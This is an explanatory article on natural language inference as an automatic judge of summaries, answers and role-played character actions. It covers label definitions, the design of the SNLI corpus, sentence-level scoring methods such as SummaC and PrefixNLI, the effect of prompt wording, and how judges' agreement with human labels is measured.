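# Natural language inference as an automatic judge of generated text and behaviour

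## What entailment, neutral and contradiction mean

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Computer scientists took it up as a test of language understanding, at first calling it "recognizing textual entailment". According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the newer name became common after Bill MacCartney's 2009 doctoral dissertation. NLI models are now also used to check whether a summary follows from its source article, whether a chatbot's reply fits its assigned persona, or whether a simulated character acts as the original character did. A model used this way is a judge, and the label it gives to a pair of texts is its verdict.

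The premise is the text that the judge takes as given. The hypothesis is the text that it tests against the premise. Suppose the premise records an everyday action: "Maria locked the café and walked home in the rain." Here are three hypotheses, one for each label:

- "Maria went outdoors." The premise entails this.
- "Maria had forgotten her umbrella." This is neutral. She may have, but the premise does not settle it.
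- "Maria took a taxi home." The premise contradicts this.

Swapping the premise and hypothesis can change the label. If "Maria went outdoors" is the premise and the longer sentence is the hypothesis, the label changes from entailment to neutral, because people go outdoors for many reasons. Swapping doesn't affect contradiction, since the taxi and the walk exclude each other in either order.

### Textual and logical entailment

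In logic, a premise entails a conclusion when the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. NLI usually works with a looser relation, textual entailment. The standard definition comes from Ido Dagan and his collaborators, who organised a series of public competitions on the task. In the version in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a premise entails a hypothesis if someone who reads the premise would typically conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The definition assumes a common understanding of language and ordinary background knowledge. By this standard, Maria's premise also entails "The café was closed when she left", although this does not follow in strict logic because she might have locked the customers in.

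*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) collects cases where one sentence textually entails another without logically entailing it. "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France", because readers know that Paris is in France. "Most of the passengers in the crash survived" textually entails that some died. Logically, the sentence would still be true if everyone had survived, but readers assume that the writer would then have said so.

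There are also logical entailments that no reader would accept as textual entailments. A self-contradictory text logically entails every sentence, including sentences on unrelated subjects. A set of axioms logically entails a theorem whose proof takes a hundred steps, but nobody reading the axioms would infer the theorem. Each step of the proof may be an obvious inference, so a chain of textual entailments, unlike a chain of logical ones, may not give a textual entailment from the first statement to the last. Although textual entailment has a looser standard of proof, it is not simply logical entailment with extra cases added.

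Korman and colleagues also criticise the standard definition itself. If John entered a million-ticket raffle, a reader would infer that he most likely lost. But the text leaves open who won, so they deny that it entails his losing. The definition can also miss entailments. If a man is enjoying a relaxing bath, it follows that he has no morbid fear of bathing, but a reader would be unlikely to think of that. Their amended definition drops the reference to likelihood and asks whether a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the hypothesis. The raffle case matters in practice because a judge that applied "most likely true" literally would mark any statistically safe statement as entailed, even if it had nothing to do with the premise.

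*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* objects that this approach to inference offers no normative basis for deciding whether an inference is correct. The word "justified" in the amendment does add a norm, but it doesn't specify who the typical reader is. Korman and colleagues accept that this varies and conclude that entailment holds relative to a group of readers. For example, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, who know the city, but not for people who have never heard of it. For a judge of fictional characters, the relevant group might be fans of the series or people who don't know it, and the two groups would not always agree.

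Extra text in the premise can also cancel an entailment, which never happens in classical logic. A passage from the children's book *The Giving Tree* ends by stating that the tree was happy, and so entails that it was. Adding the next sentence, "But not really", removes the entailment. Extra text can cancel weaker inferences too. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of a group of people sitting around a rectangular table. It is reasonable to guess that they are having a work meeting, until one learns that they are toddlers. The verdict can therefore depend on how much of the surrounding text the premise includes.

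Contradiction is loose in the same way. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, follow earlier work in counting two sentences as contradictory when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". In their example, Cassie hates coffee and buys coffee every day. Both statements can be true if her job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues, whereas no explanation could reconcile a logical contradiction. When somebody's behaviour is labelled a contradiction, it may only mean that the premise leaves out the explanation.

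*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) uses stricter definitions in its annotation guidelines for Hebrew sentence pairs. A hypothesis is entailed only if it must be true given the premise, and contradicted only if it must be false. Annotators judge each pair without outside knowledge. Applied literally, these rules would make the example of the Algerians in Paris neutral. The meaning of "entailed" therefore depends on the instructions that the annotators, or the judge, followed.

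### How the Stanford corpus obtained its labels

For many trained classifiers, those instructions come from one dataset, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It has 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as earlier collections of comparable quality.

The premises were existing photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Workers could use their knowledge of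 the world as well as the caption, which the Hebrew guidelines forbid. Because every worker wrote one sentence of each kind, the three labels were almost equally common.

The photographs addressed a problem in earlier datasets, where it was often unclear whether two sentences were about the same event. Suppose one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and another describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they are about the same sinking, and otherwise they are neutral. A dataset needs one policy for all such pairs, but Bowman and colleagues point out that either policy causes problems. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost nothing counts as a contradiction except broad universal claims. If they always assume one, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". When both sentences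 are tied to one photograph, it is natural to assume a shared event, though this does not remove every doubt. Likewise, Maria's taxi contradicts the walk only if both sentences are about the same journey home.

For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without seeing the author's. A label became the official, or "gold", label if at least three of the five people picked it. That happened for 98% of the pairs checked, and agreement was weakest on neutral.

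A hypothesis is neutral in this scheme if the premise neither entails nor contradicts it. *e-SNLI* (2018), a later extension of the corpus, defines the label this way. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as "all the other cases", and *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) calls it a catch-all. A neutral hypothesis need not be half right, plausible or even on the same subject as the premise. The hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick is neutral, and so is a remark about the price of copper. The corpus contains mostly hypotheses like the one about the puppies, because workers had to write something that could describe the photo. Its training data therefore gives a classifier few examples of irrelevant hypotheses.

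A classifier learns its annotators' habits along with the labels, and those habits may not carry over to another dataset. The best neural network that Bowman and colleagues trained on their corpus correctly labelled 77.6% of its test pairs, but only 46.7% of those in SICK, another dataset with three similar labels. On SICK, it labelled more neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the two projects presented the task to annotators were partly responsible.

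### From a pair of texts to a verdict

A classifier of this type turns each pair into three numbers. In the 2015 design, one part of the network converts the premise into a list of 100 numbers and does the same for the hypothesis. Further layers take the two lists together and produce a raw score for each label: *z*<sub>E</sub> for entailment, *z*<sub>N</sub> for neutral and *z*<sub>C</sub> for contradiction. (Later classifiers generally read the two texts together from the start, so that they can compare them word by word.) The last step, called softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. For entailment the formula is

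$$p_E = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. The exponentials make every value positive, and the shared denominator makes the three sum to one. Suppose the umbrella hypothesis received scores of 0.5 for entailment, 2.0 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. The probabilities would be 0.175, 0.786 and 0.039, and the verdict, the label with the highest probability, would be neutral.

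A low probability of entailment is not evidence of contradiction, because nearly all the remaining probability may be on neutral, as it is here. The label alone also does not show how close the three probabilities were, since 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 produce the same label as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

With a prompted language model, the experimenter instead gives a general-purpose model the two texts and written instructions, and the model writes back a label. Chan and colleagues obtain their verdicts this way, with a prompt typical of NLI studies and no special training. The reply contains no probabilities, but the model computes a score for every word it might write next, and an experimenter with access to these scores can compare those for, say, "yes", "no" and "unknown". Many commercial services give only limited access to the scores or none, and then the experimenter has only the label.

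### Judging the behaviour of fictional characters

*Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (Peng and Shang, 2025) and its successor, *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), apply such verdicts to behaviour. In both, a language model plays an established fictional character. It reads a scene and predicts the character's next action, and a judge compares the prediction with the reference action, which is what the character did in the original story. One scene in the later study comes from *The Melancholy of Haruhi Suzumiya*, a Japanese series about a schoolgirl and her club. Haruhi is discussing her club's film when Koizumi, another member, asks whether there will be any actors besides Asahina, Nagato and himself. The reference action is that Haruhi is inspired to recruit people to play Nagato's minions. A prediction that she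 sets off to find henchmen for Nagato should count as entailed. A prediction that she starts sketching a poster would be neutral, and one that she declares the cast complete would be contradicted.

The 2025 study covers 83 characters and 5,141 scenes from six works, including *A Game of Thrones* and *Fullmetal Alchemist*. Peng and Shang used a language model to pick out sentences describing a character's concrete actions from plot summaries on Fandom, a site where fans document fictional worlds. The text before each sentence became the scene. They also generated a guiding question for each scene to keep the prediction on topic without giving away the answer. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

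The 2026 study covers 85 characters in two benchmarks. The first has 45 characters and 20,778 scene-action pairs. It uses the same Fandom source as the older benchmark, with two more works, but includes all of a character's actions instead of only the key ones. Each scene consists of the ten preceding actions. The second has 40 characters and 7,866 pairs from *BanG Dream!*, a Japanese franchise about girls' bands, and counts each line of dialogue as an action. Peng and colleagues split each character's Fandom storyline by time, using the first half to build a profile of the character and the second half to test the predictions.

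This work uses verdicts in two ways, one of which is to score a generated action. The judge receives the scene, the generated action and the reference action. In the 2026 version, it outputs brief reasoning followed by A, B or C, for entailed, neutral or contradicted. Each verdict covers one generated action in one scene, and the average over many scenes measures how well the model plays the part.

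The 2026 study does the other job, testing a general rule about a character, for instance that Haruhi hands out tasks without asking anyone. Peng and colleagues have a language model propose the rule, then check it against the character's recorded actions, rather than generated ones, in scene after scene of the story. The judge answers yes if the action draws directly on the rule, no if the action shows that the rule does not always hold, and unknown if the action is irrelevant or the connection is unclear. A contradicted verdict on a generated action means the prediction failed, but for a rule it is only one counterexample, and the rule may still stand if enough other actions support it.

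## Choosing the premise, the hypothesis and the question put to the judge

The experimenter has to decide which text is the premise, which is the hypothesis, how much text goes into each and how to phrase the question to the judge. Any of these decisions can change the verdict on the same behaviour.

### Which way round the texts go

The order of premise and hypothesis matters because a specific statement often supports a vaguer one that covers it, while the vaguer one leaves the specifics open. In the film scene, the premise "Haruhi recruits people to play minions" supports the hypothesis "Haruhi takes charge of group activities", because recruiting a cast for the club's film is one way of taking charge. If the two are swapped, the label is neutral, because the general sentence doesn't mention minions and Haruhi could take charge in other ways, such as by rewriting the script.

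"Supports" is the right word here because the action *entails* the general sentence only if that sentence is read as a report of this one occasion. If it is read as a description of Haruhi's habits, one act of recruiting is some evidence for it but does not entail it.

Both role-playing studies use the reference action as the premise and the generated action as the hypothesis. This order favours vague predictions. The reference action entails "Haruhi does something about the cast" or even "Haruhi reacts", although neither prediction shows any knowledge of the character. A more specific prediction, that she recruits the baseball team to play the minions, is strictly neutral, because the reference action leaves open whom she recruits. The opposite order would penalise vague predictions, since "Haruhi reacts" entails almost nothing.

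One detail of the 2025 study better fits the opposite order, with the prediction as the premise and the reference action as the hypothesis. Peng and Shang also use the verdicts to revise a character's profile as the story goes on. When a prediction is neutral, the revising model receives the complaint "relevant but not detailed statement". But if the reference action is the premise, a less detailed prediction is easier to entail, so a lack of detail does not make it neutral.

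Testing entailment in both directions makes sense when the two texts should mean the same thing, or when leaving something out counts as a fault. If a predicted action and a reference action entail each other, they are roughly equivalent. If only the reference entails the prediction, the prediction is probably too vague, and if only the prediction entails the reference, the prediction adds details of its own. A summary usually needs testing only from document to summary, because summaries are supposed to leave things out.

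Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, needed to test entailment in both directions. They studied systems that write a short explanation of why a shopper might like a product, and compared each explanation with a reference based on the shopper's own review. Precision measures how well the reference supports the generated statements, and recall measures how well the generated statements support those in the reference. When they compared statements in pairs, an older system called NRT scored 24.8% on precision but 3.7% on recall for mobile phones and accessories, a gap that testing only one direction would have hidden. Kabongo and Guigue suggest that a system can raise its precision by writing only a few statements of a kind common in the data.

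### What the judge takes as given

For a summary, the premise is normally the source document. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, point out that the test therefore measures consistency rather than accuracy. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is accurate but inconsistent, and their method should flag it, whereas a fact-checker would look for evidence elsewhere. Laban and colleagues had some reason not to worry about the difference, because earlier work had found that summarisers of the time were mostly wrong when they departed from the source.

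A character profile is a more awkward premise because it consists largely of general statements, which rarely entail specific actions. A profile describing Haruhi as bossy and easily bored doesn't entail that she recruits minions. Most actions that suit her would therefore be neutral. A profile is more useful for catching contradictions, such as when a character who has sworn never to fight starts a brawl.

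A reference action avoids this problem because it is as specific as the prediction. However, it records only one of the things the character might plausibly have done. Haruhi could have cast the minions, rewritten the scene without them or ordered Koizumi to play all of them. Any of these might have been in character, but the reference action entails only the first.

In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a character's reasoning as the premise for one of their scores. Their benchmark covers 87 characters from 19 novels and puts the same question to a model at different stages of a character's development. In one example, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. The early Harry refuses, a later one hesitates and the last one agrees. For each stage, a language model wrote a reference action and a reference thought of one or two sentences on how the character sees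 the situation. The "reasoning-action entailment" score uses the reference thought as the premise and measures whether it would justify the generated action.

The premise is the last reference thought, not the reasoning that the role-playing model gives for its own answer. Suppose the reference thought is that the bully was once a frightened boy too. If the model has Harry think "he never apologised, so I owe him nothing" and turn the man away, its answer is coherent, but the score should be low because the reference thought would not lead to a refusal. If the model has Harry sit the man down and ask what went wrong, the score could be high even though the reference action was simply to agree. Several actions can follow from one thought, so this premise allows a wider range of answers than a reference action does.

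The score runs from 1 to 100 instead of using three labels, so a low number does not distinguish an action that the thought leaves open from one that it rules out. The judge also receives the reference action and, in the same reply, rates how well the model's action matches it, so the two ratings may influence each other. The reasoning score was six to eleven points lower than the action score in every condition of the main experiment. This does not necessarily mean that the models were worse at reasoning, because the judge's instructions combine three checks in the reasoning score, and failing any of them can lower it.

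An experimenter can also combine texts into one premise. Chan and colleagues do this to test whether an explanation reconciles two apparently contradictory statements, such as that Cassie hates coffee and that she buys it every day. The judge first receives the original premise and the explanation together, and must find that they entail the hypothesis. It then compares the premise with the explanation, and must not find a contradiction. This second test is meant to catch explanations such as "Cassie has always loved coffee", which would help to explain the purchases but only by denying the premise. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-5.6, passed the first test on 79% of the pairs and the second on 80%, but passed both on only 63%.

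### How much text to compare at once

*SummaC* gives an example of how comparing whole texts can hide an unsupported sentence. An article has four sentences and its summary has three, the last of which the article does not support. With the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, an NLI model gave entailment a probability of 0.91. When the model compared individual article sentences with individual summary sentences, it found no support for the last one.

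Laban and colleagues blame a mismatch with the models' training, because NLI datasets consist mostly of single sentences. In their early experiments, such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Split the document into *M* sentences and the summary into *N* sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every combination, with the document sentence as the premise, and record the probability of entailment, *E*<sub>ij</sub>.
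3. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest probability, which belongs to the document sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these values over the summary.

In the example, the second step gives this table of probabilities, with a row for each document sentence and a column for each summary sentence:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
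| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The highest values in the columns are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The final score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij} = \frac{0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04}{3} = 0.67$$

Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985. The column values also show which sentence lowered it, unlike a single score for the whole summary. The average can still be high when one sentence is unsupported. A ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.99 and one at 0.04 would score about 0.90, so the lowest value is also worth checking when every sentence needs to be right.

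Taking the maximum causes a different problem, because all the support has to come from one document sentence. Suppose one sentence of an article is "Maria locked the café at nine" and the next is "She then walked home in the rain." The summary "Maria closed the café at nine and got wet on the way home" follows from the two sentences together, but not from either one alone. Using larger blocks of text would help, but it would also move back towards the comparison that failed.

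The maximum also depends on a single probability, which may be wrong, so a second version of the method uses all the values in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer converts the counts into a score for the sentence. On six collections of summaries that people had checked, this version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five percentage points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones, so guessing gives 50%. An earlier attempt to use NLI models without splitting the text reached 52% accuracy on a different test.

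#### Single claims

A sentence can contain several claims, some supported and some not. Kabongo and Guigue therefore had a language model break each review into statements that each cover one feature of the product. For example, the model extracted "the material feels cheap", "it runs true to size" and "it has a really cute design" from a sweater review, and left out the shopper's remarks about buying it for a sister. They acknowledge that this extraction makes mistakes, and a judge that later receives the statements cannot correct them.

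They then compared the generated statements with the reference in two ways. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored each statement against the full reference explanation. A trained NLI classifier, DeBERTa, compared each generated statement with each reference statement separately and kept the highest probability of entailment, much as in *SummaC*. The table gives the precision, in per cent, of six systems on mobile phones and accessories.

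| System | Against the full explanation | Against single statements |
|---|---:|---:|
| XRec | 32.3 | 10.4 |
| Att2Seq | 28.2 | 11.0 |
| CER | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| PETER | 22.4 | 16.2 |
| PEPLER | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| NRT | 11.1 | 24.8 |

The ranking is reversed, except that CER and PETER keep their order relative to each other. The reversal is most extreme for phones, but XRec had the highest precision against full explanations and the lowest against single statements in four of the five product categories. In the fifth, toys, Att2Seq had the highest precision by both methods.

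Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to the size of the unit. That is plausible, since a statement such as "it looks cute but feels cheap" may be supported by the full explanation of the sweater but not by any single statement. However, they changed the judge as well as the unit, so their results cannot separate the two effects. They say that comparing every pair with a large language model would have cost too much, but running DeBERTa on the full explanations would have been a cheaper control. Which system looked best depended on the method, but all six did poorly with both methods, and none exceeded 33% precision in any category.

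#### Unfinished sentences

It would be useful to catch an unsupported claim while a language model is still writing the sentence, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) extends entailment to unfinished text. A premise entails a fragment if it entails at least one sensible completion of that fragment, so a fragment that already contains an unsupported detail fails however it continues. Suppose the premise is that Maria locked the café and walked home in the rain. "Maria took a" passes because it could continue "walk home in the rain", but "Maria took a taxi" fails. There are only two labels, so the fragment gets the same label whether the premise contradicts the taxi or doesn't mention it.

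Earlier systems had the model complete the whole text before checking it. This was slow, and an error in the ending could count against a good beginning. Harary and colleagues instead trained a judge on fragments. They built their tests from summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words or a comparison with a correct version revealed them. A fragment counts as entailed if it stops before the first error, and as not entailed if it includes all of that error. They left out fragments that stop partway through an error, because the annotations don't show how to label them.

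They measured success by F1 on the unsupported fragments, which combines the share of errors that a judge finds with the share of its warnings that are right. On one test their judge scored 78.1, against 72.9 for MiniCheck, an existing judge of similar size designed for complete sentences. On the other test, which used errors that language models had made without being told to, the scores were 47.6 and 33.3. Before it was trained on fragments, their judge scored 69.8 and 27.5 on the two tests, so the improvement came from that training.

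A score of 47.6 is still not high, and early detection is harder. On fragments covering less than about a third of a sentence, the judge scored 27.0, up from 4.9 before the extra training. It could still steer a summariser away from unsupported words. With its help, a three-billion-parameter Llama model produced summaries as faithful as those of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while using half the memory.

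### How to phrase the question

With a prompted model, the experimenter can define the labels in the prompt, and different experimenters define them quite differently.

Chan and colleagues use a standard NLI prompt. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is "most likely true given the premise", contradiction if it is most likely false, and neutral if neither. The judge replies with one word. They avoided inventing their own criteria because earlier studies had found that language models used as judges are highly sensitive to complex or unfamiliar instructions. Their wording brings back the raffle problem, since John most likely lost.

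Peng and colleagues' prompt for scoring generated actions uses the same three relations but adds a gloss in brackets to each. Entailment is "following the same character logic", neutral is "reflecting a different facet", and contradiction is following a contradicted character logic. These glosses change the standard prompt's comparison from whether one event follows from another to whether both events reveal the same kind of person. They also make the test less directional, because if one action follows the same logic as another, the reverse is true too.

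A separate prompt tests rules. The judge receives the character's name, the action and a statement, but not the scene, and must decide whether the statement "directly supports" the character in taking the action, answering yes, no or unknown. The question treats the statement as support for the action, but the definition of "no" treats the action as evidence against the statement. Neither "yes" nor "no" requires strict entailment. For example, "Haruhi takes charge of group activities" does not entail that she recruits minions, but it can help explain why she does.

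Suppose Haruhi orders Kyon, another club member, to borrow costumes from the drama club. The table compares this action first with the reference action, that she is inspired to recruit minions, and then with the rule that she takes charge of group activities. The verdicts are ones a reader might reach by following each prompt closely, not recorded model outputs.

| Texts compared | Prompt | Likely verdict | Reason |
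|---|---|---|---|
| Reference action and costume order | Standard | Neutral | Recruiting minions leaves open whether she sends for costumes. |
| Reference action and costume order | Action scoring | Entailed or neutral | Both show her pressing people into service for the film, but costumes might count as a different facet. |
| Costume order and rule | Standard | Entailed or neutral | The order shows her taking charge once, which may not establish a habit. |
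| Costume order and rule | Rule testing | Yes | Giving the order is a direct instance of taking charge. |

The same pair of texts can thus move from neutral to entailed without any change in the behaviour. For role-playing, the looser scoring prompt is attractive because it can give credit to an action that suits Haruhi but did not happen in the story. However, "character logic" is open to interpretation. One judge may see two orders from a bossy director, while another may see one decision about casting and one about wardrobe. The next section compares the verdicts with human labels, which can show whether people apply the glosses in the same way.

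The prompt can also change what counts as a contradiction. Suppose the predicted action is that Haruhi shyly asks whether anyone would mind playing a minion and says she'll understand if they refuse. As an event, this fits the reference action well because she is still recruiting minions, but under the scoring prompt it could count as a contradiction because she is behaving like a different person. With the rule prompt, a single exception is enough for a "no". If Haruhi once leaves the planning to Koizumi, she does not *always* take charge, but under the standard prompt the general sentence could still be most likely true.

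The phrasing of the rule matters too. In a faster version of their method, Peng and colleagues instruct a model to rewrite the proposed rules using cautious expressions such as "may" and "tends to". Taken literally, "Haruhi may take charge of group activities" is compatible with almost anything she does, including sitting quietly. A judge that reads "may" this way will find few counterexamples, while one that follows the instruction about "always" may find many.

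Peng and colleagues also tried a prompt that doesn't use the language of entailment. The judge compares the generated action with the reference action on intent, emotion, content, stance and causality, and marks each as "matched" or "not matched". The instructions allow paraphrases and minor differences, which makes "matched" easier to apply than "same character logic". But "not matched" also covers cases where the reference action gives too little information to judge, so if the story doesn't show how Haruhi felt, every prediction about her feelings is marked "not matched".

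## Choosing a judge and checking it against human labels

Two judges can give different verdicts on the same texts and question, so the experimenter has to choose one and check how often its verdicts match human labels.

One option is an NLI classifier, such as the DeBERTa model in the study of product recommendations. It takes little compute to run, but it cannot take instructions. If an experiment needs "entailed" to mean "following the same character logic", the classifier will still use the meaning from its training data.

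A prompted language model can follow such a definition and take the scene into account. However, each verdict costs much more.

Distillation is a compromise in which the experimenter has a large model judge a sample of the real cases, then trains a small classifier to reproduce its judgments. The small classifier learns the special definition and takes little compute to run, but it also learns the large model's mistakes and adds some of its own.

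### Measures of agreement

Suppose people label 2,000 pairs of texts that a judge has also labelled. The counts below are invented, but the rate at which people agree with each verdict matches a real check by Peng and colleagues, discussed later.

| Judge's verdict | People say entailed | People say neutral | People say contradicted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entailed | 543 | 57 | 0 | 600 |
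| Neutral | 40 | 920 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 46 | 354 | 400 |
| Total | 583 | 1,023 | 394 | 2,000 |

Judge accuracy is the share of all pairs on which the judge's label matches the human label. Here it is (543 + 920 + 354) / 2,000, or 90.85%.

Precision, or per-verdict agreement, uses one row of the table. Of the 600 pairs that the judge labelled entailed, people gave 543 the same label, so the precision of "entailed" is 90.5%. Recall uses one column. People labelled 583 pairs entailed, and the judge gave 543 of them the same label, so the recall of "entailed" is 93.1%. The recall of "neutral" is 89.9% and that of "contradicted" is 89.8%.

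Balanced accuracy is the average of the three recalls, 91.0%. It is close to ordinary accuracy here because the judge does about equally well on every label. The two can differ greatly when one label is rare. If 96% of pairs were entailed, a judge that labelled every pair entailed would have an accuracy of 96%, but its recalls would be 100%, 0% and 0%, for a balanced accuracy of 33%.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would arise by chance. The judge calls 30% of pairs entailed and people call 29.15% entailed, so if the two were unrelated they would both say "entailed" on 0.30 × 0.2915 of the pairs, or 8.7%. Adding the same product for the other labels gives a chance agreement of 38.3%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

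$$\kappa = \frac{0.9085 - 0.3826}{1 - 0.3826} = 0.85$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers also use kappa to compare two people's labels, which shows how clear the task is before they test a judge.

Calculating the area under the ROC curve (AUC) requires the judge's probabilities as well as its labels. In the table, the judge labels as entailed 93.1% of the pairs that people call entailed and 4.0% of the other pairs (57 of 1,417). These two percentages give one point on a graph. Lowering the probability required for the "entailed" label would raise both, and moving this cut-off through its whole range traces a curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen entailed pair gets a higher probability of entailment than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 50%. A judge that returns only labels gives a single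 point, and even a high AUC does not show which cut-off to use.

### How well the judges do

Researchers used to test such judges on one task at a time, which made them hard to compare. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, factual claims and paraphrases that people had already checked against a source. It reduced every label to consistent or inconsistent, so neutral and contradicted texts both counted as inconsistent.

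Their best single method was an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, which had an average AUC of 81.5%. The sentence-by-sentence method from *SummaC* was almost level at 81.4%. A third method, which generates questions about a text and checks whether the source gives the same answers, reached 80.7%, and the next best only 72.2%. Averaging the scores of the top three raised the AUC to 86.0%, because they often made different mistakes. (These averages cover nine datasets, since the *SummaC* model's training data overlapped with the other two.)

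The NLI model's AUC ranged from 72.7% on one set of dialogue responses to 89.4% on one set of summaries. A good average AUC is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on a new kind of text, such as the actions of fictional characters.

The human labels were also sometimes wrong, so even a judge that made no mistakes would have disagreed with some of them. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 cases that all three leading methods got wrong and concluded that the human label was wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 cases, they found 10 wrong labels.

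#### Small classifiers and prompted models

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested automatic judges on 3,000 answers that five language models gave to general, medical and encyclopedia questions. Three people compared each answer with a reference answer, and their majority vote decided whether it was correct. The NLI classifier received the model's answer as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis, each paired with the question. This order suits long answers, which can add detail and still entail a short reference.

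In a second version, Balamurali and Cheng added a check for whether the reference answer appeared word for word in the model's answer. The table also includes BEM, an older model built for comparing answers. The correlation column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for verdicts unrelated to the human labels and 1 for perfect agreement. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

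| Judge | Accuracy | Correlation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NLI classifier with word match | 84.5% | 0.66 | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.64 | 82% | 87% |
| NLI classifier | 83.6% | 0.65 | 81% | 91% |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.55 | 87% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 0.00 | 63% | 37% |

The abstract gives the accuracy as 89.9%, but that figure does not appear in the results table, where the best is 84.5%.

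About 73% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 73% accurate. An accuracy of 84% is only about 11 points above that baseline, and Llama scored below it. BEM's accuracy is close to GPT-4o's, but BEM accepts about a third of the wrong answers.

An NLI classifier thus matched a far larger model on this task. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. Both prompted models also had to reply with a single digit without reasoning first, which Balamurali and Cheng blame for Llama's result. The study shows that a small classifier can be good enough for short factual answers, but it doesn't show that one would match the best prompted judge today. Accuracy also varied by subject, with the leading judges scoring over 90% on one set of encyclopedia questions but only 65–74% on medical ones.

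Training on the task can matter more than the kind of judge. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference as a Judge*, had three small language models assess loan applicants and give reasons. They labelled 1,872 reasons by hand. In 3.9% the model got a fact wrong, and in 17.6% the logic was backwards, as when a model cites a weakness as grounds for a favourable decision. The judge checked for factual errors by testing whether the applicant's details implied the reason, and for logical errors by testing whether the reason implied the decision.

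Wu and colleagues then trained most of the judges on two thirds of the labelled reasons and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been used for testing. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Factual errors, before training | Factual errors, after | Logical errors, before training | Logical errors, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
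| DeBERTa-v3-large (NLI classifier) | 67% | 88% | 62% | 95% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 60% | 89% | 54% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 82% | 51% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | not trained | 51% | not trained |

Ordinary accuracy would have been useless here, since a judge that approved every reason would have been right about the facts 96.1% of the time. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B approved almost every reason. GPT-4o was the best untrained judge of facts by balanced accuracy. DeBERTa ranked the reasons slightly better, with an AUC of 84% against GPT-4o's 80%, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 was a poor choice for its scores.

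GPT-4o scored close to chance on logical errors. It was asked only whether one text implied the other, with no explanation of what kind of error to look for. A clearer prompt might have helped, but about 1,250 labelled examples were enough to bring even a small classifier to 95%.

### The cost of judging

Testing rules about a character takes many more verdicts than scoring its actions. Peng and colleagues arrange the rules in a tree, with general rules at the root and rules for particular kinds of scene on the branches. Building a tree for one character in their Fandom benchmark took an average of 58 calls to the model that proposes rules and about 40,620 calls to the judge, a ratio of about 700 to one. For the *BanG Dream!* characters, the averages were 37 and 12,060.

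The numbers are uneven because one generating call can propose several rules, and the judge must compare each rule with every recorded action. A Fandom character has about 230 actions in the half of the story used to build the profile. At each point in the tree, the method sorts the actions into at most eight groups and proposes three rules for each group. The root alone can therefore have 24 rules and need about 5,500 verdicts. The judge must also check which scenes meet each rule's conditions, and the process repeats on the branches.

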